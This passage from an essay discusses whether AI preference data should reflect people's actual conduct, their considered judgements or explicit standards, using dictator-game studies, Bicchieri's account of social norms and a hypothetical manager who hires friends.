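In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues similarly combined people's choices over several rounds of three other games and compared them with self-reported behaviour such as donating, commuting and protecting the environment. Both studies relied on what people said they had done. Someone who likes to appear generous may give more in a game and also remember more good deeds, which would raise the correlation without making the game a better guide to conduct. Observing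 behaviour directly, as with the assistant and the bucket, avoids that problem but is hard to arrange 14 days in a row.

What counts as error is also disputed. Maria may give to a charity but ignore an email about volunteering because she thinks her money helps more than her time. The correction would treat that difference as noise that hides how generous she really is. If gifts and volunteering both measure the same generosity, their correlation of 0.02 suggests that a single act has a reliability of only about 0.02. Using 0.02 instead of 0.2 in the formula turns the observed correlation of 0.14 into a "true" correlation of 1.4, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. Either the two behaviours don't measure the same thing, or the figures come from studies too different to combine.

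Combined measures suit an AI developer who wants to know whether annotators are fair-minded in general. They are less useful to one who wants a chatbot to give a manager good advice about a bonus, because the manager has to make one decision in one setting, and he may need advice about exactly the circumstances that the correction removes.

### Predicting a person and predicting an average

Two field studies from 2013 seem to disagree about the dictator game. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran a version of it at bus stops in Las Vegas, with people who did not know they were in an experiment. A stranger who said he was leaving town gave a waiting passenger some casino chips. In one version, he also mentioned that the passenger could share them with another man standing nearby. None of these passengers shared, but passengers who knew they were in an experiment did give some chips away.

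Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner had people play a dictator game and later sent them a letter containing money that seemed to be meant for someone else. People who had given money away in the game were more likely to return the letter. This suggests that choices in the game reflect something about the person, although returning a stranger's letter depends as much on honesty as on generosity, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez count the study's findings as mixed.

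These findings are compatible, because one concerns how much people give and the other which people are more considerate. Suppose three managers give away $2, $3 and $4 out of $10 in a game. If they later give $1, $1.50 and $2 out of $10 at work, the game has predicted their order correctly, but each manager gave twice as much in the game as at work. If they instead give $3, $4 and $2 at work, the average is the same as in the game, but the manager who gave the most in the game gives the least at work.

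A reward model learns from pooled answers, so the developer mainly needs the averages to be right. If 60% of annotators choose equal shares and 60% of similar people divide bonuses equally, it may not matter whether the same people would do both. The low correlations in Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's experiment would then be less worrying than they look. Although FeldmanHall and colleagues' result doesn't show how individuals' answers relate to their choices, it is more worrying for a developer because the average answer was so far from the average choice.

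But matching averages could also be a coincidence. Annotators might choose equal shares because the answer sounds kind, while managers choose them to avoid arguments. The two percentages could then agree for bonuses but differ widely for an inheritance, where the family may argue however the money is divided. If the same people who chose equal shares on the screen also divided money equally, the developer would have more reason to think that a common judgement produced both choices, and that the match would extend to new questions. Individual correlations also matter if the developer wants to select annotators who are fair in their own lives.

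### What this implies about annotators

The people in these experiments were mostly students and other research volunteers. They were not labelling data for an AI system, so any conclusion about annotators is an inference from a different group doing different tasks. It is reasonable to infer that a single click from Maria is a poor guide to how she will divide her team's next bonus. She gives up nothing by clicking, and the click has little in common with dividing a bonus. In games with real money, single choices predicted later conduct only weakly unless the game closely resembled that conduct.

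A developer can't use the experiments to work out how large the gap is for annotators, or even its direction. The experiments also don't show that annotators are insincere. Maria may believe in equal shares but find them hard to live by when she is the one who would lose $1,500.

The gap between Maria's answers and her conduct may be smaller when she has nothing to lose. Many everyday decisions about fairness fall to people who get no share themselves, such as a parent dividing a cake between two children or a director setting bonuses for a team she isn't on. Maria is in much the same position as an annotator. Her answers might predict fairly well how she would divide other people's money, but be a poor guide to how she would divide her own. FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants all chose between another person's pain and their own profit, so their results provide little evidence about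 decisions where the person has no stake.

A developer could test this directly by paying about 400 annotators to judge 20 cases about dividing money, such as the manager's bonus. Months later, the same people would do an ordinary typing job in teams of four, with one member doing about half the work. Each person would then privately decide how to divide a bonus, knowing that one decision per team would count. A random half would divide their own team's bonus, and the rest would divide another team's. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 between people's judgements and their decisions across the whole group, and a lower chance within each half. Another group that did the typing job without judging the cases first would show whether the judging had changed how people divided the money, as training an AI seems to have done in Treiman and colleagues' games.

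If 70% of the annotators had chosen equal shares on the screen, 68% divided another team's bonus equally, and only 40% divided their own team's bonus equally, the developer could treat the on-screen choices as a reasonable guide to how people divide money when they have no share in it. The developer would also know that the chatbot will often advise a manager who is about to share in a bonus to divide it equally, though most people in his position don't.

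## Whether training data should match conduct or judgement

If annotators favour equal bonuses and most managers don't pay them, the data are at fault only if answers ought to match conduct.

Hiring raises the same question, because people can condemn favouritism and still practise it. Helen, who manages a sales office, sincerely believes that nobody should get a job for being the manager's friend. In ten of her recent hiring decisions, one of the two finalists was a friend of hers. She hired the friend eight times, although in five of those cases the stranger had done better on a work test. The two strangers she hired had both done better on the test than the friend. Her company wants an AI assistant to help managers choose between applicants, and could train it on Helen's decisions or on her opinion of favouritism.

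### A norm that people often break

Helen's record might suggest that her office has no norm against favouritism. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains how the norm could exist anyway. In *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, she defines a social norm by what people know, expect and prefer. Suppose the rule is to hire the best applicant, whoever they know. A manager counts towards the norm's existence if she knows the rule applies to hiring and would prefer to follow it on two conditions:

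- **Empirical expectation:** she believes that enough other managers follow the rule.
- **Normative expectation:** she believes that enough people expect her to follow it. Some managers also need to believe that these people might punish her for breaking it.

On Bicchieri's account, a norm exists if enough people prefer to follow it on condition that others follow it and expect them to. People follow the norm if enough of them also think these conditions hold. Suppose that 16 of a company's 20 managers would stop hiring friends if they thought the others had stopped and expected the same of them, but only four of the 16 think so. The company can then have a norm against favouritism that most of its managers break. If the other 12 came to think the conditions held, they would start following the norm without changing their view of favouritism.

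Helen may therefore be less of a hypocrite than she looks. Her full view may be that nobody should hire friends, but that she won't be the only manager to turn hers away. A survey that asked only whether favouritism is wrong would miss her condition about other managers. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, suggests a way to check for such conditions. People accept "nobody else pays" as a reason for not paying their dues, which makes paying them a social norm. They don't accept "the other soldiers did it" as a reason for killing prisoners, because the rule against it is a moral norm, which they regard as binding whatever others do. A developer could ask Helen whether "everyone hires friends" would excuse her.

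Bicchieri also reports that many studies find no correlation between people's personal beliefs about what is right and their behaviour, even for honesty. People's beliefs about what their group thinks is right predict their behaviour better. To predict whom Helen will hire, a developer should therefore ask her which choice she thinks her colleagues would consider right.

Conduct can also mislead us about norms. Bicchieri cites a report on the Ik, a starving people who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. They obeyed the norm of returning favours but went to great lengths to avoid situations where it applied. Helen could do the same by filling a job without advertising it, and the records would show no rejected strangers. People may also follow a norm that most of them dislike. If every manager hires friends because she thinks her colleagues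 expect loyalty, the records will show all of them doing something that perhaps none of them wants to do.

Bicchieri calls her definition a rational reconstruction, not a description of how people deliberate. She doesn't say how many people are "enough", so the definition can't settle whether 16 managers out of 20 make a norm. But it shows that a gap between judgement and conduct may come from what people believe about one another.

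### Learning from what Helen did

The argument for training on conduct has three premises:

1. Choices have costs that talk usually leaves out.
2. What a person gives up for something shows how much she values it.
3. An assistant should give each consideration the weight that the person gives it.

Helen can condemn favouritism without losing anything, but she may lose a friendship if she turns down a friend. Klockmann and colleagues cite studies in which people supported socially desirable policies as long as the policies didn't harm them. For example, people wanted self-driving cars to minimise total harm, except when they imagined being in the car. Helen's choices may also reflect things she knows but didn't mention. She may have seen a friend calm an angry customer, a skill that a work test could easily miss.

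Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge the second premise. It relies on the idea of revealed preference, which assumes that people act to get what they prefer. AI researchers often use a version that allows for mistakes. With two applicants, it becomes:

P(Helen hires the friend) = σ(β × (value of hiring the friend − value of hiring the stranger))

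Here β measures how reliably Helen acts on what she values, and σ is the logistic function used in reward models. She hired the friend 80% of the time, so β times the difference in value must be about 1.4. If β is 1, she values hiring the friend 1.4 points more than hiring the stranger. If β is 0.5, the difference is 2.8 points. If β is −1, she values hiring the stranger 1.4 points more and tends to do the opposite of what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that choices alone can't rule out this last explanation, even if researchers favour simpler explanations, although nobody would take it seriously.

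Helen's choices might not reflect her values for more plausible reasons. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) discusses prejudice, weak self-control and adaptation to bad institutions. Helen may trust people who resemble her, and her friends mostly do. She may dread an awkward conversation tonight more than having a weak salesperson next year. Or her own boss may hire through connections and expect her to do the same.

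Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections was common. In the European Union, 68% of people agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Kazeev and Phan regard preferences for such practices as rational adaptations to bad institutions, and argue that training AI on these preferences would help keep those institutions in place.

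These answers show what people think is common, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. They don't show that people approve of it. That weakens Kazeev and Phan's claim that the majority holds bad values, but it gives them another reason to worry about the assistant. If the assistant recommended friends because managers had hired friends, each manager would have more reason to expect favouritism from the others, and the 12 who were waiting for their colleagues to stop would keep waiting. But Kazeev and Phan base their argument on research into institutions, not on measurements of how AI systems have affected norms.

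A developer who prefers to train on conduct could try to correct the records for prejudice and weakness. He would want to remove the effect of Helen's dread of awkward conversations but keep the effect of her knowledge of how a friend treats customers. Her record doesn't separate the two, so he has to go beyond her conduct, either by asking her or by deciding for himself which reasons are good.

### Learning from what Helen thinks

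The alternative is to train on considered judgement, meaning what people endorse after they have the facts and time to think. This assumes that people endorse some of their motives and regret others, that they can tell which are which when asked properly, and that an assistant should help them act on the motives they endorse. If Helen regrets passing over five stronger applicants, an assistant that learned to pass over stronger applicants would be copying her mistakes.

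Ordinary preference data may not capture considered judgement either. Kazeev and Phan point out that users say they want honest AI but tend to reward agreement when they rate its replies. If an AI told Helen in one reply that her friend was the weaker applicant and in another praised her instinct for people, she might well choose the second, even though she would want the truth if she thought about it. A developer who wants her considered judgement has to give her the relevant facts and a chance to revise her answer.

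Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a version of this idea in which an AI system satisfies the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This works if Helen changes her mind because she learns that most of the friends she hired left within a year, but not if she comes to care more about loyalty as she gets older, since neither her earlier nor her later view is better informed. A system trained on the earlier view would also keep it. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, the usual methods fix the preferences when developers collect the data, and the deployed system does not update them automatically.

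Critics can object that giving a judgement takes little effort, and that the judgement may ignore trade-offs people are right to make. Helen may never have thought about what her admirable-sounding rule would require. If a stranger's former employer can vouch for his reliability, it seems odd to ignore ten years of evidence that a friend is reliable. In some of the five cases, her decision may have been better than her rule.

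The company could deal with the objection by including in its question what Helen would have to give up. It could show her both applicants' files from one of the five cases, remind her what she knew about her friend, and ask whom she should have hired. She might conclude that a friend's reliability should count if a stranger's referee could have vouched for the same thing, but that affection shouldn't. That judgement, which she would need her record to reach, would be more useful to the company than either the record or her original rule.

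Even careful judgements can be bad. In the survey Kazeev and Phan cite, fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on the job is never justifiable. Some might change their answer after reflection, but they might not. Helen's judgement also reflects only her own view, and the strangers she rejected had no say in it.

### Learning from a standard for the job

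A third possibility is to give the assistant explicit standards for its job. The argument is that a hiring assistant affects applicants as well as managers, and applicants have claims that a manager's choices and opinions may not reflect. If so, the assistant should follow standards that everyone affected helps set, and preference data should serve only as evidence of what those standards should be.

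Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for this approach. They say annotators already judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and usually aren't reporting what they would want as users. They think a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality. A single score is less suitable for hiring, where fairness and loyalty can conflict and people may not agree that one can compensate for the other.

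They want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, but don't think every opinion must carry equal weight. If most annotators overlook a kind of discrimination, developers might instead choose annotators from among the people it harms most directly. At Helen's company, that would mean consulting applicants who know nobody there.

Kazeev and Phan are wary of negotiation because people with bad values may negotiate a bad standard. They instead propose a fixed minimum, under which an AI system should aim to be competent and must be accurate, honest and lawful. Above that minimum, it can adapt to local views. Their example of what can go wrong when an AI system follows local preferences is that it might help with nepotistic hiring.

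But the minimum may not rule out all favouritism, because it doesn't include fairness. Suppose two applicants are equally good, the law lets a private company prefer a friend, and Helen openly gives friendship as her reason. An assistant that recommended the friend could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, but the other applicant could still reasonably call the decision unfair.

Klockmann and colleagues also call for explicit ethical guidelines instead of a simple aggregation of people's choices, because sharing the training made the dictators in their experiment more selfish. They don't say what the guidelines should contain, and they describe public involvement as a difficult question for democracies.

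The main objection to explicit standards is that someone has to choose them. Kazeev and Phan reply that preference data have the same problem, because the data depend on which annotators a company happened to pay. A published standard is at least easier to challenge, and they want developers to explain their choice and revise it in public.

They also consider the criticism that their minimum reflects Western values. They accept that it comes from a particular tradition but say each part should be judged by something other than popular preference. A factual claim can be false however many people like it. This is a good defence of accuracy but less convincing for fairness in hiring. Sales figures can show which applicant did the job better, but not whether a manager may choose a friend over an equally good stranger.

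The people writing the standard therefore need evidence of what the public thinks is fair, perhaps from consultations like OpenAI's. Suppose 70% of respondents say a manager may break a tie between a friend and a stranger in the friend's favour. A developer who wanted to match public judgement would train the assistant to allow this. The people writing the standard would first ask why respondents held that view, and might learn that most had imagined being the manager and few had imagined being the stranger. They could then reject the majority view, but should explain why. They should also look at managers' conduct, because a rule that hardly any manager follows may be too demanding, though managers may just find it inconvenient.

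### When people act more fairly for the AI

Suppose the company tells Helen that her next ten decisions will train the assistant, and she hires three friends instead of eight. Players in the ultimatum games similarly rejected unfair offers more often when they knew they were training an AI.

Helen's new decisions are distorted if the data should match ordinary conduct, because the assistant would learn that managers hire fewer friends than they do. If the data should match considered judgement instead, her new decisions may be better than the old ones, because knowing that other managers will follow her example may have made her act on a view she already held.

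But she may also be trying to impress the company. If the three friends she hired were the only ones who had beaten the stranger on the work test, her choices would fit her stated rule. If she turned down friends who had done better, she probably overcorrected. The company could also ask her after the training which decisions she still thinks were right. For someone writing an explicit standard, the new decisions might also show that managers can hire without favouritism when they have a reason to, so a strict rule may not be too demanding.

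The same reasoning applies when training an AI makes people less fair, as it did when the Frankfurt dictators shared the training with others. A developer can't reject Helen's fairer decisions because the training caused them and accept the dictators' more selfish ones as their true preferences. A developer who wants to match conduct has to say in which setting, and the most obvious choice is the setting where people will use the assistant.

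### Predicting, advising and deciding

A gap between judgement and conduct can be a fault in the data, depending on whether the AI system is meant to predict what people will do, advise them or decide for them.

| The assistant's task | What the training data should match | How the other evidence helps |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whom Helen will hire | Her conduct | Her beliefs about her colleagues may show when she will change |
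| Advise Helen | Her considered judgement, within limits that protect applicants | Her conduct shows where she may need a reminder |
| Decide whom to hire | An explicit standard for hiring | Public judgement helps to set the standard; conduct shows how hard it is to follow |

The company may want to predict Helen's hiring decisions to find out where favouritism is likely. It would predict five of her ten decisions correctly by assuming that she always hires whoever does better on the work test, and eight by assuming that she always hires her friend. For this purpose, her biased choices are better data than her opinion of favouritism. The company should keep the prediction off the hiring screen, though, because Helen could easily take "most likely hire" as a recommendation.

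An assistant advising Helen should help her make a decision she can defend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It also respects the interests of others and the person's own values, which may conflict with her immediate request. In Helen's case, it could point out that the stranger did better on the test and ask whether she knows something about her friend that the test missed. If she asked it to invent a weakness in the stranger's application, it should refuse.

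The chatbot that answers the question about the $10,000 bonus is also giving advice, so the developer shouldn't reject annotators' answers merely because managers tend to divide bonuses differently. But he still needs to know whether the annotators would stand by those answers after thinking about what each team member would gain or lose.

If the assistant rejects applicants without asking Helen, her considered judgement is no longer enough, because the applicants have no reason to accept one manager's view of fairness. The company needs a standard it can show them and defend, including a rule for choosing between a friend and a stranger who are equally good candidates.
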